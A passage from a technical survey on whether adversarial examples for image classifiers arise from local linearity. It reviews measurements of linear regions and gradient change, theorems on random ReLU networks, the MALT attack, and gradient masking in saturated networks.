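| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 1.78 | 1.60 to 2.02 |
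| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.84 | 1.65 to 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 1.67 | 1.47 to 2.03 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the original and adversarial images do not share a linear region, and that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions. The first conclusion is well supported and refutes the strong claim for these networks. The second depends on what counts as nonlinear. A signed gradient step probably changes the inputs of many hidden units faster than random noise does, so it should cross more region boundaries over the same distance. But it also changes the score faster, by a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image if the score is linear with equal weights. A line that crosses 1.78 times as many boundaries could therefore cross far fewer per unit of change in the score.

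In the same experiments, networks with standard training had about three times as many pieces along FGSM lines as DiffAI networks, with median ratios of 3.05 on MNIST and 3.37 on CIFAR-10. Compared with PGD-trained networks, the ratio was 1.48 on CIFAR-10 but 0.88 on MNIST, where the PGD-trained network had more pieces than the standard one. That MNIST result is an exception to the paper's statement that "adversarial training tends to make networks more linear". A network's robustness also doesn't necessarily come from having fewer boundaries. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proves that an input has no adversarial examples nearby if the network's total variation, a measure of how much its output changes across the data, is small enough. A network can meet that condition with many boundaries or few.

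### How close is the nearest boundary?

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, at random initialisation, the average number of linear regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of regions in a deep network can grow exponentially with its depth, but typical networks are much simpler, so a step should cross far fewer regions than that growth might suggest.

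They checked this on fully connected MNIST networks by counting the linear regions on lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the number of regions was almost equal to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value over 20 epochs. So each neuron adds, on average, about one boundary to the whole line.

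The nearest boundary is nevertheless very close. Hanin and Rolnick computed the Euclidean distance to it with a version of the formula that Croce and colleagues use for the ℓ∞ distance. For 10,000 random points, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of neurons. Points from the training and test sets gave similar results.

For a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, this puts the nearest boundary between 0.002 and 0.008 away. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an FGSM step on MNIST at ε = 0.25 has a Euclidean length of 0.25 × 28 = 7, about a thousand times as far. Even a change of one grey level per pixel has a length of 0.11. So the whole box around an image almost never fits inside one region, which was the condition for FGSM to be provably exact on a two-class network. These figures don't show how many boundaries the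 step crosses, because the nearest boundary usually lies in another direction.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the distance to the nearest region boundary is a rough lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example, because a network is unlikely to classify two inputs from the same region differently. The strong form of the linear explanation instead places the adversarial example in the same region as the original. Both are possible, since a steep enough linear function can change class over any distance. But with regions this small, the adversarial example is likely to be in a different region more often than not.

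### What a 250% change in the gradient means

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the weak claim would be enough for the linear explanation. To test it, they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece of the line. They averaged the relative differences, giving longer pieces more weight. Over all the images tested, the average was more than 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation.

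A difference this large can't come from a change of direction alone, because two gradients of equal length differ by at most 200%, when they point in opposite directions. If the error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the original gradient, an average above 250% means the gradients along the line were, on average, at least one and a half times as long as the original. A gradient that grows while pointing in roughly the same direction makes the attack stronger than the linear estimate.

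The softmax can also make a loss gradient grow, even when the margin is linear. The paper describes the gradient at the original image as the one that FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. For two classes, this is the gradient of the margin times minus the probability of the wrong class. Suppose the margin is exactly linear, and a signed step raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.1 to 0.9. That probability averages 0.5 along the step, so the loss gradient differs from its starting value by 400% on average. Yet no sign in the gradient changes, and FGSM is still the best possible attack. If the 250% figure describes loss gradients, much of it could come from the softmax.

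If it describes the gradients of the logits, the gradient would change a great deal along the line, and the weak claim would be false for these networks. FGSM could still work, because the change in a score depends only on the part of the gradient that lies along the step. A CIFAR-10 gradient has 3,072 entries, and it can change greatly in directions perpendicular to the step without affecting the result. Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured only lines on which FGSM had succeeded. Since the prediction changed on every one of them, the gradient of the margin must have pointed the right way on average.

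Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the gradient has some structure on a larger scale than single regions. Integrated gradients, a method for attributing a prediction to individual pixels, averages the gradient along a line from a black image to the image of interest. For three CIFAR-10 networks, these lines had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces. Excluding cases that needed more than 1,000 samples, about 137, 150 and 269 evenly spaced gradients were enough to get within 5% of the exact result, or one gradient for roughly every 19 to 52 pieces. Part of this may be due to averaging, which reduces error even when neighbouring gradients have little in common. FGSM doesn't get that benefit because it uses a single gradient for the whole step.

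### Choosing targets by linear theory

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) give evidence for the weak claim in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear very close to an input, where no ReLU switches, and highly nonlinear far away. They argue that networks are almost linear at the scale in between, which they call "mesoscopic" and which is the typical distance to an adversarial example.

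They measured this by dividing a step v into 100 equal parts and computing the gradient after each part. Their first measure is the total change since the start,

α = ‖∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + vᵢ)‖ / ‖∇N(x₀)‖

where N is the network, x₀ is the original image and vᵢ is the first i parts of the step. An α of 2.5 would be a change of 250%. The second measure, α_part, compares each gradient with the one just before it, again relative to the gradient at x₀. A network can have a small α_part everywhere and still end with a large α, if many small changes accumulate.

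Melamed and colleagues averaged both measures over test images for two adversarially trained networks. One was Swin-L, a transformer for ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. The other was WRN-28-10, a convolutional network for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), with a budget of 8/255. Along random directions, both measures were very small. Along the gradient, α_part was still very small, but α was larger and varied more between images.

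The step along the gradient used the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry equalled the budget, instead of its sign as in FGSM. Most pixels therefore changed by much less than the budget. If the entries of an ImageNet gradient were normally distributed, the largest would be about five times the typical size, and the scaled gradient would be about a fifth as long as the FGSM step. An FGSM step would probably change the gradient more.

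Melamed and colleagues also point out that α was nearly the same for the two networks, even though an ImageNet image has about 50 times as many inputs. Under their formal definition of near-linearity, α should shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A similar α in both networks is compatible with this but supports it only weakly, especially since the ImageNet budget was half as large. They also prove near-linearity for a simplified two-layer network with a smooth activation function whose slope never falls to zero, which excludes ReLU.

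In a second experiment, they compared the logits along a line to an adversarial example with the straight lines predicted by the gradient at the original image. The two were very similar in the cases they plotted, though the match was worse for an image on which other attacks had failed. They suggest that networks are less linear in the directions of hard-to-find adversarial examples, which would also explain why α varied so much.

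Their attack, MALT, puts the idea to practical use. Many attacks try to move an image into a particular wrong class, and on ImageNet there are 999 to choose from. The usual choice is the classes with the highest logits after the correct one. On a linear classifier, though, the nearest class by Euclidean distance is the one with the smallest value of

(logit gap) / (length of the difference between the two classes' gradients)

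Suppose one class's logit is 2 below the correct class's and gains on it at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. Another's is 4 below but gains at a rate of 4. The second class is half as far away, even though its logit is lower. MALT divides the gap by the rate in this way for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and attacks the nine with the smallest results. It uses the Euclidean length of the gradient difference as the rate, but when the budget limits the change to each pixel, as in these tests, the correct rate for a linear network is the ℓ1 norm. MALT's ranking is therefore only approximate even for a linear network.

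Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses as its standard test. They used nine adversarially trained networks, four for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on eight of the nine networks it succeeded on a few more. Swin-L's robust accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images out of 5,000. MALT was about five times faster on ImageNet.

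MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it runs fewer attacks. MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 9,727. Only 1,800 of AutoAttack's passes belong to the part that does the same job as MALT. The linear ranking helps by making AutoAttack's other three attacks unnecessary. In one case, MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit, which AutoAttack never tries.

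MALT's success shows that gradients at the original image help identify which classes an attack can reach. But MALT then takes 100 steps towards each target class and computes a new gradient at every step, so its success doesn't show that one gradient is enough to get there.

These results need not conflict with the 250% figure. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including some with standard training, and followed full signed steps. Melamed and colleagues followed shorter steps and tested only adversarially trained networks, some of them transformers, so their results are weak evidence about ReLU networks with standard training, which FGSM fools most easily.

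### The right direction but the wrong size

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features, in networks with standard training. They measured how far an image can move before its features depart from the linear prediction. They count a departure when the squared size of the change in features is off by more than about 10%, or when the cosine between the actual and predicted changes falls below 0.9.

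The encoders departed from the linear prediction after very small changes to the image. In random directions, the median distance at which this happened was 0.15 grey levels for ResNet-50, a convolutional ReLU network, and ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 across all seven encoders. These distances are root-mean-square changes, so an FGSM step with ε = 1/255 counts as one grey level. For comparison, rounding an image to whole grey levels changes it by about 0.29. In the direction to which it is most sensitive, ResNet-50 usually departed from the linear prediction before 0.007 grey levels, the smallest change tested.

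Random directions are a severe test of linearity, however. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a random step typically has only about 1/388 of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient. A change in the gradient equal to 0.26% of its length could double this small effect if it lay along the random step, but would hardly affect an attack that follows the gradient. A network can therefore have a small α in Melamed and colleagues' sense and still depart early from the linear prediction in random directions.

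Their measurements of ODIN are more relevant to FGSM. ODIN, a method for recognising images unlike the training data, takes one step along the sign of a gradient, just as FGSM does. It uses the gradient of the logarithm of the largest class probability, and the step makes the network more confident. ODIN also divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax, which makes the softmax almost linear. Any departure from the linear prediction therefore comes from the encoder, which avoids the ambiguity in the 250% figure.

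Szymkowiak and colleagues tested ODIN on four ImageNet classifiers, two of them ResNet-50s, with a step of 0.357 grey levels. On both ResNets, the step went beyond the linear range for every image. Across the four models, the score still changed in the direction the gradient predicted for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. The gradient therefore predicted the size of the change poorly, even though the step was only about a third as long as the smallest FGSM step that changes every pixel by a whole grey level.

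Longer steps could do worse, and results from untrained networks may be misleading here. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that the gradient changes little within a ball around the input for convolutional networks with random weights, but training can greatly shorten the linear range. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the median range in random directions fell from 13.2 grey levels before training to 0.12 after it for ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. ResNet-50's range was already short before training and fell only from 0.26 to 0.15.

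Adversarial training did not lengthen the range on their measure. For ResNet-50s trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, the median departure in random directions stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, whatever the training budget. The mean square of the linear prediction, however, fell by a factor of about 1,700 between the smallest and largest budgets. As the predicted change shrinks, a deviation of a given size becomes a larger share of it. These networks could therefore respond much less to perturbations, and deviate less in absolute terms, without staying within 10% of their linear predictions over a longer range.

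They also tested DeepFool, an attack that uses the linear approximation to compute the shortest step to a class boundary, then goes 2% further. The first step would always change the label on a linear classifier, but it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images on their four classifiers. The median change in the score was still 66% to 94% of what the gradient predicted, so many of these steps fell only a little short.

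DeepFool's steps also suggest why FGSM can succeed even when the linear prediction is poor. The median first step was only 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. An FGSM step with a budget of 4/255 is at least 30 times as long, so it could have only a tenth of its predicted effect and still carry many images across a boundary. Adversarial training moves the nearest adversarial examples further from the image, which removes most of this margin, so an error in the linear prediction can then determine whether the attack succeeds.

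## Why can one gradient remain a good guide across many linear regions?

A step can cross many linear regions while the gradient stays nearly the same. Each ReLU in a wide network contributes only a small part of the gradient, and the parts that change along the step tend to point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows slowly. Several papers prove versions of this for networks with random weights, as at the start of training. The theory covers only special cases of trained networks.

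### A network with random weights

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analysed a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

The sum runs over the hidden units. The entries of each weight vector wᵢ are independent normal random numbers with variance 1/d, so each vector has a length close to 1. Each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. A random network has no correct answers, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input at which f has the opposite sign.

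The number entering each ReLU, wᵢ · x, follows a standard normal distribution, and about half the units are active. The output adds up k terms with random signs and divides by √k, so its typical size does not depend on the width. Its standard deviation is √½, or about 0.71. The gradient is a similar sum, taken over the active units only:

∇f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢwᵢ

This adds about k/2 vectors of length 1. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has length about √(k/2), much less than k/2. Dividing by √k gives the gradient a length of about 0.71 as well.

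The output is therefore about 0.7 in size, and it initially changes by about 0.7 per unit of distance along the gradient. If that rate held, a step of length about 1 would bring the output to zero. An input the size of a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) has length 55, so the step would be less than 2% as long. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* points out that even on a linear function with random weights, changing the sign takes a step of order ‖x‖/√d. No attack could therefore do much better.

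### Three scales

Whether the rate holds depends on how far the step goes. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales, including the mesoscopic one at which Melamed and colleagues later tested trained networks:

- At the microscopic scale, the step is much shorter than 1. If it is short enough, no ReLU switches and the network is exactly linear.
- At the mesoscopic scale, the step may be longer than 1 but is still much shorter than √d. Many ReLUs switch, yet the gradient barely moves.
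- At the macroscopic scale, the step is comparable to √d, the length of the input itself, and the function may be very complicated.

In a network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, for example, the nearest boundary of the input's linear region is on average about 0.0001 away, so a step of length 1 leaves the region almost immediately.

A unit switches if the step takes the input across the plane where wᵢ · x = 0. Because the direction of wᵢ is uniformly random, the probability of this is the angle between the old and new inputs divided by π. A step of length 1 at right angles to the input turns it by about 1/√d radians, so each unit switches with probability

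1/(π√d) ≈ 0.57%

That is about 57 of the 10,000 units. Each one adds or removes a vector of length 1 from the sum that makes up the gradient. The squared length of the change is therefore about 0.0057, compared with 0.5 for the gradient itself, and the gradient changes by about

√(0.0057 / 0.5) ≈ 11%

of its length. If the 57 vectors all pointed the same way, the change would be 81%. The table repeats the calculation for other step lengths.

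| Step length | Units that switch, out of 10,000 | Change in the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3% |
| 1 | 57 | 11% |
| 11 | 630 | 35% |
| 55 | 2,500 | 71% |

The step of length 11 roughly matches the budget Goodfellow and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the pixels' standard deviation. At that length the gradient has changed noticeably but is still a good guide.

The form of the ReLU also limits how much the gradient changes between regions. Since ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the network is the sum of a linear function and a function built from absolute values. The gradient of the linear part points along Σ aᵢwᵢ, taken over all units, active or not, so its direction is the same for every input. Moving in this direction changes the output about 71% as fast as moving along the network's full gradient. Bubeck and colleagues note that their ReLU theorem would also hold for a step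 in this direction. One perturbation, either added or subtracted, would then work on most inputs.

### From a steady gradient to a changed prediction

Suppose the output is positive and the attacker moves a distance L against the gradient. If the gradient changes by at most G along the way, then

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − L(‖∇f(x)‖ − G)

so the output must become negative once L is large enough, provided G stays well below the gradient's length. In the example, take an output of 0.7 and a step of length 2. The linear estimate of the fall is 1.41. The gradient changes by about 0.11 in absolute terms, which can reduce the fall by at most 0.21, so the output ends at −0.5 or lower.

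In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) prove a limit that gives the probability that a step of a given length reverses the output's sign in very large networks. With ReLUs, the output's standard deviation equals the gradient's length, so a step of length L reverses the sign whenever the output is within L standard deviations of zero. The probability is about 68% for a step of length 1, 95% for 2 and 99.7% for 3.

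### The theorem for ReLU networks

Bubeck and colleagues' second theorem makes the argument rigorous for ReLUs. Let γ be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. The final version of the paper requires

- k ≥ C₁ log⁶(d) log(1/γ)
- d ≥ C₂ log³(d) log(1/γ)
- d/log(d) ≥ C₃ log⁴(k) log(1/γ)

where the Cs are constants. The width can thus be much smaller than the number of inputs, or much larger, up to roughly exp(d^0.24). Under these conditions, a single gradient step changes the sign with probability at least 1 − γ, and its length is at most a constant times √log(1/γ), whatever d and k are.

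The paper proves a similar result for smooth activation functions, but ReLUs need a different proof. With a smooth activation, the second derivatives of f determine how fast the gradient changes. They are of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the gradient changes by about R/√d over a distance R. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero inside each linear region and undefined at the boundaries. Its gradient changes only when it jumps at a boundary, so Bubeck and colleagues have to count the units that switch.

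The count of 57 applies to a step chosen without looking at the weights, but an attacker computes the gradient from the weights. Moving against the gradient pushes active units with aᵢ = +1 towards their switching points, which raises the expected number of switches only from 57 to about 66. A different step of length 1, designed to switch the units nearest their switching points, could flip more than 500 of them and change the gradient by about a third, making the approximation much less accurate.

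The theorem bounds the gradient's change for every step up to a given length at once. The proof first takes one fixed step and one fixed direction, and shows that the gradient's change in that direction is almost certainly small. It then adds up the probability of an exception over a fine grid of steps and directions. The size of the grid grows exponentially with d, but each probability is small enough that the total stays small. The proof must also cover the steps between grid points. For smooth activations, neighbouring steps have similar gradients. For ReLUs, Bubeck and colleagues show that at most 4d units can switch between a grid point and its neighbours, which is a small share when the network is much wider than d. For narrower networks, they show that few units start near their switching points and that no step up to the given length can make many of the others switch.

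These bounds are very loose at realistic sizes. For 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, the explicit bound for wide networks allows the gradient to change by about 230 over a step of length 1, but the gradient's length is only 0.71. One reason is that the proof uses an upper bound of about 7% for the chance that a unit switches, which is more than ten times the exact value. The theorem therefore describes what happens as networks grow, and the evidence for realistic sizes comes from the direct calculation and simulations.

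Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random ReLU networks for each combination of width, input dimension and depth, and tried 100 random inputs on each network. For each input, they searched for the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, the search succeeded on every input once width and input dimension both exceeded 50. It also reached 100% success with two to six hidden layers, though deeper networks needed larger widths and input dimensions.

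The 100% figure means little for the smallest networks, because a step of 20 times a gradient of length 0.71 has length 14, twice the length of an input with 50 entries. The average multiple needed and the length of the gradient are more informative. Both stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, so the step became small compared with the input, as the theory predicts.

### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

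The earliest result in this line justifies taking many small steps rather than one large step. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that an attacker who continuously recomputes and follows the gradient will almost always change the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d.

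Their proof shows only that the gradient keeps at least a fixed length near the input. It does so because each layer has far more inputs than outputs, so the layer can still produce every direction of output even when many of its inputs are switched off. This guarantees steady progress for an attack that keeps recomputing the gradient, as PGD does, but it does not guarantee that the original direction remains useful, since the gradient can turn without getting shorter. A single-step attack such as FGSM therefore needs the stronger property that Bubeck and colleagues proved.

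*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the single-step result to any fixed number of layers. The proof splits the change in the gradient into one term per hidden layer. Each term is the product of the layer's sensitivity to the input, the change in which of its ReLUs are active, and the output's sensitivity to that layer. If every term is small, so is the total change. The narrowest layer before a given point limits the number of dimensions in which a change to the input can reach later layers. With fewer dimensions to cover, the proof can use a smaller grid.

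The number of layers must stay fixed as the other sizes grow. The proof also requires the narrowest layer to be wider than log(d_max) raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers, where d_max is the width of the widest layer. No practical network meets that condition. Bartlett and colleagues also show that some limit on depth is unavoidable. If depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, and there may then be no nearby input with the opposite sign. How sensitivity declines between fixed depth and such fast-growing depth is an open question.

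Bubeck and colleagues also left open the case where the width is exponential in d. Montanari and Wu answered this by proving a single-step result with no upper limit on width, for networks with two or more layers and a broad class of activation functions. They did so by showing only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, without claiming the same for every other direction. The difficulty is again that the gradient depends on the weights. But in a two-layer network, the pattern of active units depends on the first-layer weights only through the k numbers wᵢ · x. Once those numbers are fixed, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still random, so Montanari and Wu can calculate the effect of the step as if they had just drawn those parts.

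*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that for convolutional networks with random weights, fixed depth and smooth activations, one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 95%. The paper conjectures that the result also holds for ReLUs.

### From a plain gradient step to a signed one

All of these theorems concern a step along the gradient, measured by its Euclidean length, rather than FGSM's signed step. For the two-layer random network, the result is easy to extend to the signed step, because Bubeck and colleagues' bound on the gradient's change covers every step up to a given length, including the signed one. The extension also requires checking that the signed step points in a similar direction to the gradient.

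A signed step works in this model because the entries of the gradient are close to independent normal random numbers. It therefore achieves about 80% of the effect of a plain gradient step of the same Euclidean length. A signed step of length 2.5 does about as well as a plain step of length 2, which changes the sign of the network's output about 95% of the time. With 3,072 inputs of typical size 1, that signed step changes each input by 0.045.

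A related result limits how much any other attack within the box could gain. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, between the change in a network's output and the size of the change to its input. When the size of an input change is measured by its largest entry, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at a single point is a lower bound on this ratio. The same norm is the rate in FGSM's linear estimate.

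For wide random networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues proved that the largest ratio of output change to input change is at most a constant times √ln(eL) times its typical value at one point, where L is the number of hidden layers. The factor √ln(eL) is 1 for one hidden layer and about 1.8 for ten. So unless the unspecified constant is large, no input change within the box can change the output by a large multiple of the linear prediction. The result does not show that the signed step achieves its predicted effect, and the upper bound is weaker for networks with biases.

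The theorems also assume a single output, which corresponds to two classes. In a random network with several outputs, the difference between any two logits is a random network with one output, so the same reasoning applies to an attack aimed at one rival class. This reasoning does not address the problem that arises when the loss gradient combines several rival classes.

### Trained networks

Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a "theoretical confirmation" of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. That description is fair for random networks, but people attack trained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

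*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) answers this question for "lazy" training, in which a network is so wide that it can fit the data while each unit's weights stay very close to their random starting values. Wang and colleagues considered two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units in which no unit's weight vector moves further than a constant divided by √m. On a given input, only about √m units can then differ from their initial on/off state. That is too few to alter the gradient much, so one gradient step still changes the prediction. The result holds for every network within that distance of its starting weights, whatever the training method, including adversarial training.

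The width conditions are again demanding. The network needs at least d^2.4 units, which is nearly nine million for an MNIST image, and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant were 1, no width would satisfy both conditions for MNIST. The experiments suggest that the conclusion holds beyond these conditions. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and shrank the images to vary the number of inputs from 25 to 784. Every network had a test error below 1%. The shortest gradient step that changed a network's classification, as a fraction of the input's length, closely followed the predicted 1/√d scaling.

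A second experiment shows how little the weights must move before the theorem no longer applies. Wang and colleagues trained networks adversarially, limited how far each weight vector could move, and attacked them with PGD. At full image size, with perturbations a fifth as long as the input, robust accuracy was zero when the limit was well below 25/√m. When the limit was slightly above 25/√m, training could produce networks that withstood the attack completely. For m = 1,000 hidden units, this threshold is about 0.8, while the weight vectors start with a length of about 28, so moving each one by about 3% of its length was enough on this easy task.

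Small movements can have such a large effect because training coordinates them. The random-network argument relies on the contributions of different units being unrelated, which training does not guarantee. Related contributions could help or hurt the attack. The 57 units that switch in the earlier example would account for only about 1% of the gradient if training aligned the contributions of all the active units, but they could change the gradient by most of its length if training aligned only those 57. The scores of some trained ImageNet classifiers moved by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, which suggests that the gradient is less steady after training than the random model implies.

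Adversarial examples still seem to lie close to the original inputs after ordinary training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. But the attack recomputed its gradient at each step, so this is evidence that the networks are vulnerable, not that the gradient stays steady.

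*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained until the loss approaches zero on examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Such training favours networks that separate the classes using small weights. The paper proves that these networks have adversarial examples close to every training input, even when a robust network that fits the same data exists. The perturbation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training inputs with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. One such vector works for the whole dataset, and an attacker can compute it without any gradient.

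For random data, the theorem covers training sets of up to roughly √d examples. In experiments on synthetic data, the same perturbation also worked with as many as d^1.5 examples, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Vardi and colleagues use an example to explain why small weights can make a network fragile, and the same example shows how one gradient can fail. It has d training inputs, each of length √d and along a different axis. Half are in the positive class and half in the negative. The network has one hidden unit per input, with weights pointing along that input and no bias. At each training input, the matching unit outputs 1 and every other unit receives exactly zero.

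For an input from the positive class, adding 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to the negative class turns on all the negative units. Each unit contributes −4/d, for a total of −2, so the output falls from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of 2.8, however large d is.

FGSM can't find this perturbation. If a ReLU's derivative at zero is taken to be zero, as is usual, the gradient at the training input involves only the one active unit. FGSM therefore changes a single coordinate, and it would need a budget of √d to bring the output even to zero. With 784 inputs, that budget is 28, although changes of 0.14 are enough to reverse the prediction. Starting from a random point nearby would activate about half of the negative units, so they would contribute to the gradient.

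## Does the attack depend on the ReLU, or does it work on other networks too?

FGSM also works on networks without ReLUs. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained an ordinary sigmoid network that classified 97.6% of MNIST test images correctly. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.25, it classified none of them correctly. The attack needs a gradient that the computer can represent and that still describes the loss at the end of the step. Some activation functions don't meet both conditions, and even the ReLU's exact gradient is often not the best one for an attacker to use.

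### How the activation function shapes the gradient

Backpropagation from the loss to the input multiplies by the derivative of every activation function it passes through. In a ReLU network, these derivatives are the 0s and 1s in the matrices D₁ and D₂. With other activation functions, the matrices contain other numbers. In the table, σ is the sigmoid and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

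| Activation | Formula | Derivative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 0 or 1, with a jump at t = 0 |
| GELU | t · Φ(t) | Continuous, between −0.13 and 1.13 |
| SiLU | t · σ(t) | Continuous, between −0.10 and 1.10 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | Continuous, at most 0.25, close to 0 at both extremes |

A GELU network has no linear regions, so only the weak claim can hold for it. Montanari and Wu's theorem for random networks covers a broad class of activation functions.

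Smoothness helps most over short steps. If a unit's input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the ReLU's derivative goes from 0 to 1, while the GELU's goes only from 0.42 to 0.58. If the input moves from −3 to 3, both derivatives go from about 0 to about 1. In the random ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units, making the step ten times as long increased the change in the gradient only from 3% to 11%. In a smooth network, the change is proportional to the step's length when the step is short, so it shrinks faster than in a ReLU network as the step gets shorter.

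*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the loss gradient changes direction over an attack step by taking the cosine between the gradients at the two ends of the step. This measure works for any activation function, and it equals 1 if the direction has not changed. *SORA* proves that for short steps the shortfall from 1 depends on the second derivatives of the loss. That result applies well to GELU networks, but it does not account for the kinks in a ReLU network, where the second derivatives do not exist.

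The sigmoid causes a different problem because its derivative falls from 0.25 at t = 0 to about 0.00005 at t = 10 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at t = 40. Derivatives this small weaken FGSM only when the computer rounds the gradient to zero, as Burfitt and colleagues saw after long training. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and its derivative, computed as σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), is then exactly 0.

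### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli wanted to remove the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They took inspiration from biological neurons, whose branches respond like switches and so add up only about ten to a hundred inputs linearly. To get a similar effect, they added a training penalty that pushes every unit towards a flat part of its activation function. For a ReLU, the penalty is max(0, t), where t is the unit's input, so it is zero when the unit is inactive. For a sigmoid, the penalty is the function's derivative. They found it essential to increase the penalty's weight gradually during training.

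They compared these saturated networks with networks trained normally and networks trained on FGSM examples. Each cell gives accuracy on the original MNIST images, then accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.41% | 99.35%, 5.62% |
| On FGSM examples | 92.27%, 81.71% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 99.32%, 83.83% |
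| With saturation penalty | 97.01%, 94.43% | 95.24%, 94.59% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

The saturated networks were trained without adversarial examples but performed better under attack than the networks trained on them. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported resistance to iterative attacks. They attributed this resistance to very flat input-output functions and to weight distributions with a few extreme values.

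A month later, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, offered a simpler explanation. They trained their own three-layer networks with the saturation penalty and saw the same apparent robustness; the sigmoid version had 96.6% accuracy under FGSM. But more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in a normal network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

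Brendel and Bethge fixed this by computing the gradient on a slightly modified network, in which they multiplied each sigmoid's input by a factor below 1, called the gain. With an input of 40, a sigmoid outputs 1 and its derivative is useless. With a gain of 0.1, it outputs 0.98, but its derivative with respect to the original input is about 0.002, which a computer can easily handle. They took the signs from the modified network and applied the step to the original one, where accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In their ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, and scaling down the last layer's outputs reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

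This shows that the penalty can make a network look robust when it isn't. The same may not be true of Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks, since Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code and said their versions might differ. But the original paper's FGSM figures are no longer good evidence that nonlinearity protects a network.

### Linear pieces that do not join up

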